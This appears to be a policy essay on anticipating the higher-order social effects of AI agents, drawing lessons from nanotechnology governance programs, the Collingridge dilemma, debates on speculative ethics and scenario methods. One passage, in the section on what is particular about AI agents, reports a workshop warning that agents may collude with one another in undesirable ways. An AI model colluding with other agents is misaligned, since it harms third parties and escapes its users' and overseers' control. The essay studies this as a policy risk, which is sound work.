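# Anticipating the Higher-Order Social Effects of AI Agents: Lessons from Nanotechnology Governance

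## Higher-order effects, AI agents and the nanotechnology programs

Once adopted, a new technology affects many people who never use it. Employers redesign jobs around it, competitors change their prices, and legislatures eventually write rules. Researchers in technology assessment, the branch of policy research that studies these consequences, classify them by order. A first-order effect is what a technology does directly for its user. A higher-order effect arises when people, firms and institutions respond to earlier effects.

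AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. An agent might compare insurers, fill in the forms and buy its user a policy. Before release, the developer can test how well one agent serves one customer, but that test doesn't cover what happens once millions of customers use agents, insurers respond with their own, and a regulator intervenes.

Nanotechnology, the study and design of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, posed a similar problem twenty years earlier. From about 2003 to 2016, public funders in the United States and Europe paid social scientists to prepare for its consequences before most of the expected products existed. These researchers wrote scenarios, ran surveys, convened citizen panels and worked in laboratories, with uneven results. Their work shows what each method can and cannot find out early.

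### Orders of effects

Joseph Coates, who led a technology assessment program at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in the 1970s, gave the standard illustration in 1971. He took television as the example. Porter (1995), in *Technology Assessment*, set out the chain in six orders:

1. Households gain a new source of entertainment and information.
2. People spend more evenings at home and fewer in the clubs and bars where they used to meet.
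3. Neighbors see less of one another and know one another less well.
4. Near-strangers find it hard to act together on shared problems, and many feel isolated.
5. Family members turn to each other for most of their psychological needs.
6. Husbands and wives cannot meet such heavy demands, and some divorce.

The first line describes what a television set does, and every later line describes how people responded once many of them owned one. One family with a set would have missed some evenings at the club, but the club emptied because most of the street bought sets within a few years. A careful trial of one television in one household would have found the household content and would not have revealed the effect on the club.

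Porter called the exercise "semi-serious" and added that Coates's companion chains for the automobile and the refrigerator also end in divorce at the sixth step. A method that leads from three such different machines to the same outcome puts few limits on what its author can conclude. Longer chains are also less likely to hold. If each of the five later steps had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. Divorce also had other causes in those decades, including changes in the law and in women's employment, so even a historian with all the figures would struggle to say how much television contributed.

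Shorter chains of effects are easier to anticipate. *Technology Assessment*, a guide from the International Association for Impact Assessment, describes what happened when Whirlpool introduced a household trash compactor in the 1970s. The first-order effect was less bulky garbage. Residents then began to worry about where the compacted waste would go, the press took up the story as an environmental cause, and towns banned the machines because they believed that dense blocks of trash would endanger municipal incinerators. Whirlpool withdrew the product. Later studies found ways around the problems and compactors came back, but sales never regained their earlier pace. Each step left evidence, and calling a few incinerator operators beforehand might have revealed the concern about incinerators.

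Higher-order effects need not be harmful. The same guide describes how Whirlpool's staff followed developments in the textile industry and saw permanent-press fabrics coming. The company had washers and dryers with a suitable cycle on sale about a year before its competitors, and it gained when the new fabrics changed the market for these machines.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Early warning matters because late correction is hard. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of this difficulty in 1980. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he argued that society can control a technology in its early stages but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow".

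The second half of the dilemma follows from how higher-order effects arise. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, traces the loss of control to people and institutions that have adjusted their behavior to the technology and now have an interest in keeping it. The same adjustments make the effects visible. Nobody could observe what television did to neighborhoods until neighbors had rearranged their evenings around it, and by then broadcasters, advertisers and viewers all had reasons to resist a change.

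The dilemma holds more strongly in some cases than in others. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) identifies three assumptions behind it, about time, knowledge and power, and questions all three for present-day research. A technology that its maker keeps altering has no clearly defined early stage. Earlier technologies of the same class may provide knowledge about a new one. Some actors, such as a dominant supplier, may keep the power to change course long after the public has lost it.

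Collingridge treated ignorance about the future as normal, so he responded to his dilemma by looking for properties that keep a technology correctable. Among his remedies, Genus and Stirling list keeping more than one technical option open and favoring choices whose errors show up quickly and whose "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong, is low. He studied nuclear power, system-built high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and found recurring signs of inflexibility: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure.

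He also described a trap for forecasters that he called the hedging circle. Energy planners fear a shortage, so they assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast comes true. Such a prediction helps produce the future it describes, which is one reason the nanotechnology researchers wanted an aim other than prediction.

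### Anticipation and prediction

They called that aim anticipation. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, derived the word from the Latin for taking something into possession beforehand, and tied it to "capacity" rather than to foreknowledge. David Guston, a political scientist, directed the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University (CNS-ASU), the largest of the US programs. The center laid out several plausible futures, rather than forecasting one, so that people could argue about them and prepare for more than one.

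The reasoning goes back to Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*. They argued that a technology and its social setting keep changing each other, so nobody can predict the consequences from the technology alone. Good decisions do not require such predictions. Building codes, land-use rules and emergency plans greatly reduce hurricane damage, even though no one can say far in advance where a hurricane will strike. The US central bank moves interest rates in small steps and watches what happens. Guston and Sarewitz added that small steps work only for those who monitor the system closely enough to notice a mistake.

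The hurricane comparison makes the case look somewhat stronger than it is. Engineers know what wind and water do to a roof, but people studying a new technology early on do not know what kind of damage to expect. Guston and Sarewitz also noted that Americans more or less agree that natural disasters are bad. There is no such agreement about most social changes, since some people may welcome a quiet evening at home where others see the loss of their neighborhood.

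Anticipation is also harder to evaluate than prediction. Researchers can score a forecaster by checking whether events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. But a scenario that never comes true may still have been useful if it led a laboratory or an agency to prepare for something similar. Evidence that anticipation is useful therefore has to come from decisions that people made differently because of it.

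### What is particular about AI agents

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. Participants in a workshop held by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, treated agency as a matter of degree. In their view, more agentic systems pursue more complex goals, work in more complex environments, plan and adapt independently, and act directly on the world. By this standard, a program that breaks into a computer network on its own is more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker. Developers usually build agents by connecting a large language model to additional software, known as scaffolding, that lets the model operate a browser or run code. Consumer agents of this kind already have millions of users.

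Four properties of AI agents matter for higher-order effects. The first is that agents act. A person can ignore a chatbot's advice, but an agent that sends a message or makes a purchase has already affected a third party who never chose to deal with the agent.

Agents are also easy to copy. A second agent needs only more computing time, and it behaves like the first. One design choice, such as how hard an agent bargains, can therefore spread across a whole market within days. Many institutions rely on the effort of writing complaints, appeals and applications to limit how many they receive, and easily copied agents remove that limit.

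Next, agents encounter other agents, which produces interaction effects. These are outcomes that depend on how many others use agents and how those agents respond to one another. For example, participants in CSET's workshop warned that agents may collude in undesirable ways. Such effects can occur without anyone intending them, and an evaluator who studies a single agent cannot observe them.

Finally, a developer can update an agent for every customer overnight, which lowers what Collingridge calls the control cost of the software. Unlike a faulty batch of nanoparticles, which stays in the soil, a faulty instruction disappears with the next release. But rapid updates also make evidence go out of date, because a study of last month's agent may not describe the present one. And an update does not restore the staff a company let go when it handed their work to agents. Agents show only some of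 Collingridge's signs of inflexibility. Lead times are short and a single agent is a small unit, but the data centers behind it are large, costly and specialized.

A hypothetical chain in the style of Coates shows how these properties combine. An agent writes and files job applications for its user, who gets more interviews. Other applicants start using agents too, and each vacancy draws thousands of polished letters. Employers install agents to screen them. Applicants' agents then learn to write for the screeners, employers learn less and less from the letters, and hiring managers fall back on personal referrals, which leaves people without connections worse off. A trial with one applicant would have recorded only the extra interviews. This chain deserves the same suspicion as the one about television, since employers could respond in other ways, such as supervised tests.

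### The 2003 Act

The US government began its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 with $270 million, and annual funding reached $961 million by 2004. *Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005) describes how concern about the consequences of nanotechnology developed separately from the science. Officials promised that the technology would change most aspects of everyday life. Also in 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* warning that self-replicating machines might escape control and proposing that scientists give up some lines of research. Scholars of science and society had written almost nothing about nanotechnology by then.

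The nanotechnology initiative funded social research from the start, but not generously. Bennett and Sarewitz put the amount at about $10 million over the first four years, less than 0.4 percent of federal spending on nanotechnology. The Human Genome Project had to devote 5 percent of its spending to ethical, legal and social questions. That program was also flawed, because its social researchers worked apart from the geneticists and no decision-maker was waiting for their results.

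Congressional staff knew of this defect and tried to avoid it when drafting the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). The Act made four provisions for societal concerns. It called for a research program to identify ethical, legal, environmental and other concerns, and for wide circulation of the results. It required the new interdisciplinary nanotechnology research centers to include work on these concerns. It asked that societal research be integrated with nanotechnology research "insofar as possible". Finally, it provided for regular public discussions through citizens' panels, consensus conferences and educational events.

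The clause that introduces these provisions lists, among the matters to consider during nanotechnology's development, its possible use in creating "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". According to Bennett and Sarewitz, that wording reflected the worry of a single representative. Public participation also entered the bill through one member, a Democratic representative who traded her support for language on citizens' panels, against the wishes of the Republican majority's staff and the White House. She could do this because science bills usually pass by unanimous consent, which lets any one member block them. Senate staff wanted a national center for societal research because they expected the University of South Carolina, in the home state of their committee's senior Democrat, to compete well for it.

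The Act set out a mandate but provided few means of carrying it out. Congress authorized about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four fiscal years and reserved no share for societal research. Bennett and Sarewitz also pointed out that nothing in the Act connected social scientists' findings to any particular policy decision. The demand for integration was new, however, and gave social scientists a legal argument for a place inside the laboratory.

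### One planned center becomes two

The NSF opened a competition for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society in August 2004. It planned to give one winner about $2.6 million a year for five years, or $13 million in all. Guston reports that the foundation instead decided to "split the pot". Arizona State received $6.2 million and the University of California, Santa Barbara, $5 million, both for 2005 to 2010. Smaller awards went to the University of South Carolina ($1.4 million, to study images of nanotechnology and changes in scientific practice) and Harvard ($1.7 million, for a database of researchers and patents). Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology* (2006) put the total for the four-university network at $14.3 million.

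For Arizona State the split meant less than half the budget it had planned for. Its proposal had contained four thematic research clusters:

- Freedom, Privacy and Security
- Human Identity, Enhancement and Biology
- Environmental Health and Safety
- Equity and Political Economy

The center dropped the last two. It later replaced the privacy cluster with one on equity and responsibility, and for its second term it planned to replace human enhancement with a theme on cities.

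CNS-ASU lost its environmental cluster to a budget decision before anyone at the center wrote a scenario, which narrowed the range of futures it would consider. Mihail Roco, the NSF's senior adviser for nanotechnology, had told Physics Today that the two centers would look at short-term questions such as the safety and toxicity of new materials. Guston observed that calls for a moratorium on nanotechnology research rested largely on the same questions. The center with the most developed program of anticipation therefore had no research cluster for the harms that critics considered nearest. CNS-ASU later won a second five-year grant of $6.5 million, according to Arizona State University's *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society*, and remained active until 2016.

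### Real-time technology assessment

CNS-ASU took its working method, real-time technology assessment, from Guston and Sarewitz's 2002 article. They criticized an older pattern, which they summed up as "science proposes, society disposes". The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1974 to 1995, typified this pattern. Experts studied a technology at the request of politicians and had little contact with the laboratories where scientists made the early choices. In real-time technology assessment, social research takes place at the same time as the technical research and, where possible, in the same buildings.

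The 2002 design had four components. CNS-ASU turned it into four research programs, which correspond to it roughly as follows.

| Component in 2002 | How it works | Nearest program at CNS-ASU |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical case studies | Histories of how society responded to comparable innovations | No separate program |
| Research program mapping | Text mining and publication counts, with review by the scientists concerned | Research and Innovation Systems Analysis |
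| Communication and early warning | Media analysis and repeated surveys of attitudes | Public Opinion and Values |
| Technology assessment and choice | Forecasts, scenarios, meetings between scientists and lay people, and a record of what changes | Anticipation and Deliberation; Reflexivity and Integration |

Guston and Sarewitz illustrated the design with an example from chemistry. Researchers were designing zeolites, crystals with tiny pores that could trap particular pollutants, and someone might release them into dirty air as free-floating scrubbers. Mapping would locate the laboratories doing this work. Surveys would soon pick up the obvious worry that people would inhale the crystals, and show which groups worried most. Case studies would provide a precedent in genetic engineering, which the public had received quite differently in medicine than in food. The chemists would learn all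 this while they could still choose another crystal or another use.

The two authors sketched an ideal sequence for the last component. Social scientists work with a laboratory to write an initial scenario, S, for the effects of its research. The scientists then meet with lay people, and these meetings produce altered versions, S′ and S″. The scientists discuss these versions with colleagues and may change a research question or an application, while the lay participants learn about the research. Both groups record what they do in interviews or diaries. Finally, the assessors document whether something like S′ or S″ came about instead of S.

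Guston and Sarewitz drew from this sequence what they called a testable hypothesis, that deliberation will lead scientists to make choices that promote desirable effects and limit undesirable ones. The final step is too weak to test this hypothesis. The future may depart from S only because the first sketch was wrong, as first sketches usually are. To attribute the difference to the meetings, an assessor would need to compare these laboratories with similar ones that held no meetings, and the sequence doesn't include that comparison.

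They were more open about the practical obstacles. Nanotechnology was already too large and varied for any single assessment, so they proposed pilot projects. They also worried about participation, because people seldom take an interest in a technology before it reaches the market, and it is hard to invite the affected parties when nobody yet knows who they are. Participation is less of an obstacle for consumer AI agents, because their users can at least describe what the product does for them.

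### Foresight, engagement and integration

The center called its wider goal anticipatory governance. Guston and Sarewitz had used the phrase in nearly the opposite sense in their 2002 article, writing that technological change is largely unpredictable "and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". By 2010 Guston used it to mean a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage a new technology "while such management is still possible". He described governance as the range of options between letting a technology proceed unchecked and banning it, including licenses, liability rules, standards, treaties, codes of conduct and even protest. Governance could also take place in the laboratory.

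He divided this capacity into three activities. Foresight produces plausible futures. The center's staff wrote short scenes of life with future products, had scientists check them for technical errors, and ran scenario workshops with research groups. Engagement helps scientists and the public learn from each other, through events ranging from monthly science cafés in Phoenix to a national citizens' forum in 2008. In integration, social and natural scientists work closely together, mainly by having social researchers spend time in a laboratory and raise social questions as technical decisions come up.

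Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008), in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, argued that these activities cannot be built separately. Guston defended the claim by arguing that each activity relies on the others for inputs it would otherwise have to guess. Citizens who deliberate on a technology that does not yet exist need scenarios to discuss. Scenario writers need the close contact with scientists that integration provides. Social scientists working in laboratories need to know what the public values, which they learn from engagement.

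This is a persuasive account of what each method needs, but it doesn't prove that a survey or a citizens' panel is worthless on its own, and both supporting cases, one on human enhancement and one on urban planning in Phoenix, come from the center itself. The argument also had a financial side, since an ensemble of this kind requires long and large grants like those that sustained CNS-ASU, as Guston openly stated. He conceded other gaps too, for example that the center had demonstrated a national citizens' forum but no agency had undertaken to run one to influence policy.

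In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, Guston (2014) answered the criticisms that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that social scientists who worked so closely with the enterprise became accomplices in its overconfidence. The first two criticisms have less force for AI agents, which people can buy and try. The third may have more, because a university laboratory that depends on public grants has reason to admit social scientists when Congress asks, whereas a company can refuse them or decide what they may publish.

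### The sister programs

The nanotechnology center at UC Santa Barbara had three groups, which studied the history of nanotechnology, public perceptions of risk and the course of technological development. A renewal grant of almost $6.1 million funded the center through 2015, according to the university's *UCSB To Receive $6 Million Renewal Grant to Fund Center for Nanotechnology*.

Dutch researchers had already developed constructive technology assessment in the 1980s and 1990s, largely under a public office for technology assessment. Its practitioners map the parties and the technical options, run early, controlled experiments, and bring developers together with prospective users, so that social concerns become design criteria alongside cost and performance. Arie Rip, one of its founders, later led a program of this kind within NanoNed, the national nanotechnology consortium. Guston and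 Sarewitz borrowed the mapping and the dialogue but left out the experiments, because they wanted to begin earlier, while scientists were still producing the underlying knowledge. People can try AI agents from the first day, so the Dutch use of experiments is easier to copy for agents than it was for nanotechnology.

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies looked the least far ahead of all the programs. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, founded it in 2005 with the Pew Charitable Trusts. Its staff kept a public inventory of consumer goods that manufacturers described as nanotechnology. Guston looked at the inventory and saw little sign of the revolution that had justified the investment. He reasoned that if the goods on sale did not indicate what was coming, discussion of the larger possibilities had to start from imagined products.

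## Whether speculation about future technology can guide action

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thought much of the debate over nanotechnology went wrong when it turned to the imagined products that Guston wanted to discuss. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) argued that ethicists who assess an imagined technology tend to forget that it is imaginary, and then ask the public to act on it. The same dispute has since arisen over AI.

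### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann attacked a form of reasoning he called "foreshortening the conditional". A writer suggests that some technology may become possible, then names a consequence that needs attention now. The technology is improbable, or at least unproved, but the writer asks readers to prepare for it without returning to whether it will happen.

Nordmann's main example is human enhancement, the proposed use of technology to lift the limits of the human body and mind. He accepted that if people could ever conquer aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version of this argument, anyone who doubts today that the research will succeed is complicit in murder. This turns a duty that would hold only if a working treatment existed into a duty to support research now. Nordmann quoted nobody who said this so bluntly. The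 closest was Aubrey de Grey, an advocate of life extension, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating aging.

Extrapolation makes the step easy to miss. Nordmann cited the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralyzed patients spell out words by concentrating. The communication rate had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and the minutes suggested that at similar progress it might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that, whatever the date, steering a device by mental effort and reading a thought are different tasks, so progress on the first does not lead to the second.

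Other writers shift the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of such machines within 50 years. Nordmann replied that being unsure whether something is impossible is no reason to take it seriously. His examples of foreshortening also include the idea that growing machine agency would require changes to criminal law.

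These two examples no longer hold up. AI agents now act for millions of people, and lawyers argue about who is responsible for what the agents do. Yet Bostrom's argument had much the same form as the arguments about immortality. Readers can find a missing step by examining an argument's form, but they can decide which futures to dismiss only with evidence about the "if".

Nordmann wanted such evidence. He pointed out that with global warming, the public first satisfied itself that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. For new technologies, he proposed examining the visions behind research that already has funding. For instance, a project that treats human cells as factories with repairable machinery challenges people's idea of themselves now, whatever it eventually delivers. This test requires no guesses about the future, but it will miss many higher-order effects because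 developers seldom describe them in grant proposals. Television drew people away from neighborhood clubs, for example, though its engineers did not intend this.

### What speculation costs

Nordmann called ethical concern a scarce resource, a point he took up again with Arie Rip in *Mind the gap revisited*. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto had warned that ethics was lagging behind nanoscience. By 2009 Nordmann and Rip could count a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. They thought that much of this work had gone beyond the science. Ethicists debated implants that would read thoughts but mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their moods and personalities. Ethicists also paid little attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors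 and hospitals.

Nordmann and Rip also explained how the imbalance arose. The most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical study, because serious study of a promise makes it more credible, and hardly anyone had a reason to check the promises. Nordmann and Rip urged less speculation, open discussion of the quality of promises, and work on particular nanotechnologies, since an antibacterial surface and a smaller transistor raise different questions.

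Their publication count shows that the field grew, but not what share of the work was speculative or whether the same people would otherwise have studied brain stimulation. A philosopher who stops writing about mind reading may turn to free will rather than brain stimulation. CNS-ASU is a closer example, because it dropped its environmental cluster but kept the one on human enhancement.

Early work can also be useful when the forecast behind it fails. King, Whitaker and Jones mostly side with Nordmann in *Speculative Ethics*, but they count the Human Genome Project as a success. In 1999 its director, Francis Collins, imagined a patient in 2010 whose doctor would prescribe preventive drugs based on a battery of genetic tests. Medicine did not come close to that by 2010. The project's ethics program nevertheless helped prepare guidelines and legislation on the use of genetic information, including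 by employers and insurers. The mistake about timing did little damage, presumably because an insurer can misuse a test result long before a doctor can do much with it.

### When an unlikely outcome deserves preparation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. As King and colleagues reconstruct her argument, some speculative possibilities would bring great harm or great benefit, and people ought to find out which ones so that they can avoid the harms and pursue the benefits. This takes ethical judgment. People therefore ought to consider future possibilities, including unlikely ones, because otherwise science would develop without moral guidance until a problem had already arisen.

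She supported this with familiar cases. Rescuers will search a cave for a trapped child even when they are unlikely to find the child alive. Bacteria that resist every antibiotic would be a disaster, so it makes sense to prepare before they appear. She also distrusted the alternative of concentrating on what seems socially useful today, because fashion and prejudice influence that judgment.

Simple arithmetic supports her main point. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $10 million. A precaution that halves the chance is worth up to $5 million, even though the loss will almost certainly never occur.

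The difficulty is choosing among unlikely cases. King and colleagues objected that Roache's argument, taken literally, requires ethicists to consider every possible future. A newly synthesized chemical might conceivably destroy the ozone layer, but nobody would ban chemistry for that reason. In their version of the cave example, there are more children in other caves and too few rescuers for all of them, so the team should go first where it has the best chance. They also pointed out that resistant bacteria were already killing patients, so antibiotic resistance was a current problem that could get worse.

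Speculation is harder to use as a guide to action when the stakes are very large. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, observed that risks to human existence seem to give people reason to abandon all other projects. If the loss is large enough, any probability above zero justifies any precaution, even if someone made the probability up. The same calculation can also justify opposite actions, because one person can imagine, without evidence, a catastrophe that a technology causes, and another can just as easily imagine a plague that only that technology could have stopped.

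Roache's argument therefore refutes a blanket rule against considering unlikely cases, but it requires some evidence that the probability is not negligible, which is close to what Nordmann demanded. She conceded that some possibilities are too speculative to pursue. King and colleagues preferred to focus on current and imminent problems, but allowed exceptions. Roache's argument is also less useful for the higher-order effects in the previous section's examples, such as less informative job applications, because a moderate harm justifies preparation only if it is reasonably likely.

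### Checking the assumptions

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, accepted that speculation has a place in thinking about new technologies, provided someone clarifies how well founded its assumptions are. In practice, this means assessing each part of a scenario separately. For example, a story about employers who read workers' minds combines at least three kinds of material: brain scanners, which exist; the ability to decode any thought at will, which extrapolates from much narrower results; and the employers' behavior, which the writer made up.

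Grunwald also classed reflection on speculative assumptions as explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics. Explorative philosophy studies, among other things, what people's ideas about the future mean. In a lecture, he made the related point that people cannot intervene in a future year and can only change the present in light of the futures they now imagine.

Other philosophers drew similar boundaries. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic*, allowed far-fetched examples in basic moral theory, where they can test principles meant to hold everywhere, but found them harder to justify in applied ethics. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, was more welcoming, because speculation can bring out values and questions that would otherwise go unheard. The two positions are compatible if the required evidence depends on what the speculation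 is for. Asking a government to ban a product would then require much more evidence than raising a question at a meeting, which needs very little.

Grunwald's check works only on assumptions that somebody has noticed. A scenario writer who never thinks of the incinerator operators will not list their reaction as an assumption, and a reviewer may not notice the omission. Sorting the assumptions also doesn't establish how many weak ones are too many.

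### Plausibility in place of probability

Scenario writers at CNS-ASU asked whether a future was plausible rather than how probable it was. A probability usually rests on a record of similar cases or a tested model, and neither exists for a scene of daily life with a device that hasn't been built. Any one detailed story is also very unlikely to come true exactly. Plausibility suits anticipation because several incompatible futures can all be plausible. Cynthia Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* describes this approach in NanoFutures, the center's national scenario project. The team developed plausible visions, asked the public which it preferred, and used the answers to refine the visions.

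According to *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019), writers on scenarios treat plausibility as a necessary criterion but share neither a definition of it nor a way to apply it. If an engineer finds a scenario plausible and an economist does not, no observation can settle which of them is right. Each added detail can also mislead by making a scenario feel more complete while making it less likely.

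Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, accepted that people can judge what is plausible in the world they already know. Firefighters train for an airplane striking a nuclear plant because similar accidents have happened before. It is much harder to judge what might happen in a world that is itself only more or less plausible, a task Nordmann called "plausibility squared". The people in that world would have changed along with their technology, so present-day values are a poor guide to what they would mind. He thought that looking too hard for the future could even keep people from noticing what is happening in the present. Fracking, an old idea, surprised energy experts who were watching for scientific breakthroughs.

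Guston replied that an "ethical ostrich" who looks only at the present may help perpetuate its injustices. Nordmann's boundary is also hard to apply in practice, because many changes begin inside the known world and leave it gradually. For example, employers receive machine-written applications today, and a return to personal referrals would be a further step with many precedents. A scenario writer can set a stricter standard of plausibility by giving a precedent for each step and naming an observation that would count against it.

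### Lazar's technological horizon

How much anyone can know also depends on how far a technology has developed. Brey (2012) noted that during basic research, researchers may know nothing about the devices that will follow, so reflection on their consequences may be wholly speculative. Much of nanotechnology was at that stage when ethicists began studying it, whereas AI agents are already on sale.

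Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, defended anticipatory ethics for AI in 2025. He argued that it is especially called for when four conditions hold:

1. The technology is progressing rapidly.
2. A discovery may reach use across society within a short time.
3. The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
4. People have means of influencing the outcome in advance.

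Nanotechnology in 2005 met the third condition if one believed its promoters, but did poorly on the second. Agents do better on all four. Lazar acknowledged that the second is contested, since organizations often adopt new tools slowly, and the answer probably differs between a shopping app and a court. On the fourth, he contrasted AI with nanotechnology, where ethicists could do little to shape the product. An agent's developers decide how it behaves, but they are mostly private companies, so an ethicist's warning has an effect only if a company or its regulator chooses to act on it.

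Lazar limited anticipation to possible worlds within what he called the technological horizon, those that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI systems and institutions. Within that range he looked for hazards and opportunities, meaning features of a system that make some good or bad outcome more likely in a given setting, and did not try to predict how everything will turn out. For example, a few large platform companies already hold considerable power over their users. Agents released into that economy would tend to concentrate power further, although other forces might offset the tendency.

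This avoids the overconfidence that Nordmann criticized, but a claim that a hazard may or may not lead to harm is hard to refute, and a developer given twenty unweighted hazards still has to decide which to fix first. Lazar cited discriminatory algorithms as evidence that anticipation works. Researchers warned about them early, developers corrected some of the worst systems, and the harm has so far been smaller than a reader of the early literature might have feared. The warnings may well be the reason, but the outcome would look much the same if the early fears had been exaggerated, and Lazar offered no comparison that would separate the two explanations.

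### Institutions that do not stay fixed

Lazar had a good reason to hold present institutions roughly constant within this horizon. If both the technology and the society around it can vary freely, there are too many possible futures to study. But higher-order effects are partly changes in institutions. In the job-application example, an analyst who assumed that employers would keep reading letters as before would miss both the automated screening and the return to referrals.

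Lazar did not hold institutions completely fixed, writing that social structures and technology shape each other. For AI powerful enough to transform every sector, he thought it would be riskier to hold most things constant than to let them change, and he asked for an account of how one social order would lead to the next. This leaves out an intermediate case, in which ordinary agents may change hiring or retail within a few years while leaving courts and parliaments much as they were.

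One way to anticipate the higher-order effects of AI agents is to separate institutions by how quickly they change. An online shop can change its prices within hours. A company may need months to change how it hires, and a legislature often needs years to change a law. An analyst can assume the slow institutions stay the same, work out how the fast ones would respond, and stop after a step or two, before the uncertainties compound. This mostly requires knowledge of employers and shops, whose past behavior is on record, rather than knowledge of AI.

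### Negotiating agents and posted prices

Suppose someone claims that posted prices will disappear if everyone has a negotiating agent, and that legislators must therefore start writing rules for shopping without posted prices. Nordmann's test is to find where the person starts treating a possibility as a fact. In calling for legislation, they take for granted that everyone will have an agent and that sellers will do everything the prediction requires. Grunwald's check is then to examine each assumption separately.

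| Assumption | Support at present |
|---|---|
| Agents can shop and exchange offers | Good: consumer agents already make purchases |
| Nearly every buyer uses one | Partial: millions of people use agents, and the rest is extrapolation |
| Sellers agree to bargain | Weak: a seller can refuse, and one price for everybody is simple to run |
| Shops may stop displaying prices | Poor in many countries, where the law requires a displayed price |

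The claim fails as stated, and so does the demand for new rules. Nordmann would instead look at what shops already do, such as offering personal discounts through loyalty apps.

Lazar starts with a more modest question: what could go wrong if agents were slightly better than today's, but shops and consumer law were unchanged? One hazard is that people without agents will pay more than people with them. Suppose a product has a posted price of $100 and an agent can always get 10 percent off. If the posted price stays fixed, each user saves $10 no matter how many others use agents, so a trial with one customer would show the same saving.

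The seller might then respond by raising the posted price until the average sale brings in $100 again. When one buyer in ten has an agent, the posted price rises to about $101 and users pay about $91. When nine in ten have one, it rises to about $110 and users pay about $99. Users have then lost nearly all of their saving, and buyers without agents pay about $10 more than before. In this version, posted prices remain as the starting point from which agents bargain down. A statistics office that measured inflation from displayed prices would record a rise of about 10 percent, although the average payment had not changed.

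This calculation assumes that people buy as much as before and that competitors do not undercut the seller. These assumptions may not hold, so the calculation does not justify a new consumer code. It does justify the much smaller expense of having a consumer agency or statistics office start recording what buyers with and without agents actually pay, while there are still enough of both to compare.

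## Scenarios written by researchers, engineers and lay people

The price calculation for negotiating agents followed one chain of responses, and a single analyst chose every step. In a scenario exercise, a group writes several accounts of the future from different starting assumptions and asks other people to criticize them. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) distinguishes scenario development, the writing of the stories, from scenario planning, the wider study in which an organization decides how to respond to them.

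### From driving forces to stories

Organizers start by choosing a question, a place and a period. For example, a city's restaurant association might ask how AI agents that book tables will affect its members over the next three years. In the procedure described by RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, the group first maps the relevant variables and the links between them. It then uses a checklist of demographic, economic, social, technological, ecological and political trends to list driving forces, which are changes that could raise or lower those variables.

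Next, the group ranks the forces by importance and uncertainty. An important force with a fairly certain course, such as rising rents, goes into every scenario. The important and uncertain forces make the scenarios differ. Many groups choose two of these and cross them to get four futures:

| | Booking sites admit agents | Booking sites block agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Few diners use agents** | A few diners get the most popular tables | Booking works much as it does now |
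| **Most diners use agents** | Agents hold tables at several restaurants and cancel late | Agents telephone instead, and staff spend the evening answering them |

Writers turn each cell of the grid into a short story with characters, dates and causes. Specialists check the stories for errors, and a wider group discusses them. The grid keeps the work manageable but limits what the group will consider. If nobody thought of home delivery as a driving force, it will probably be missing from all four stories.

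The group can work out the consequences with a futures wheel, which the American futurist Jerome Glenn devised in 1971. They write a change in the middle of a sheet, here "agents book most tables", and draw a ring of direct effects around it. For example, an agent might hold tables at three restaurants until its user decides. The next ring contains the results of those effects, such as restaurants losing money on empty tables and starting to demand deposits. Further out, diners without bank cards can no longer book, and some small restaurants stop taking reservations and go back to queues.

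Coates's television story is a single path through such a wheel. Drawing the other branches reminds the group that events could have gone differently, but the branches multiply quickly. If every entry has three consequences, three rings hold 39 entries, and the group has to drop most of them, largely by instinct. The arrows also point only outward, so a simple wheel can't show feedback. Deposits, for example, would weaken the behavior that led to them by making it expensive to hold three tables.

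### The NanoFutures scenes

The NanoFutures team at CNS-ASU drafted ten descriptions of future products from claims in scientific journals, popular science and science fiction. Selin called these texts "scenes" to distinguish them from scenarios, which have a plot and a social setting. Each scene described one product and read like technical sales literature. The team deliberately left out consequences, politics, markets and ethics so that readers would raise their own concerns.

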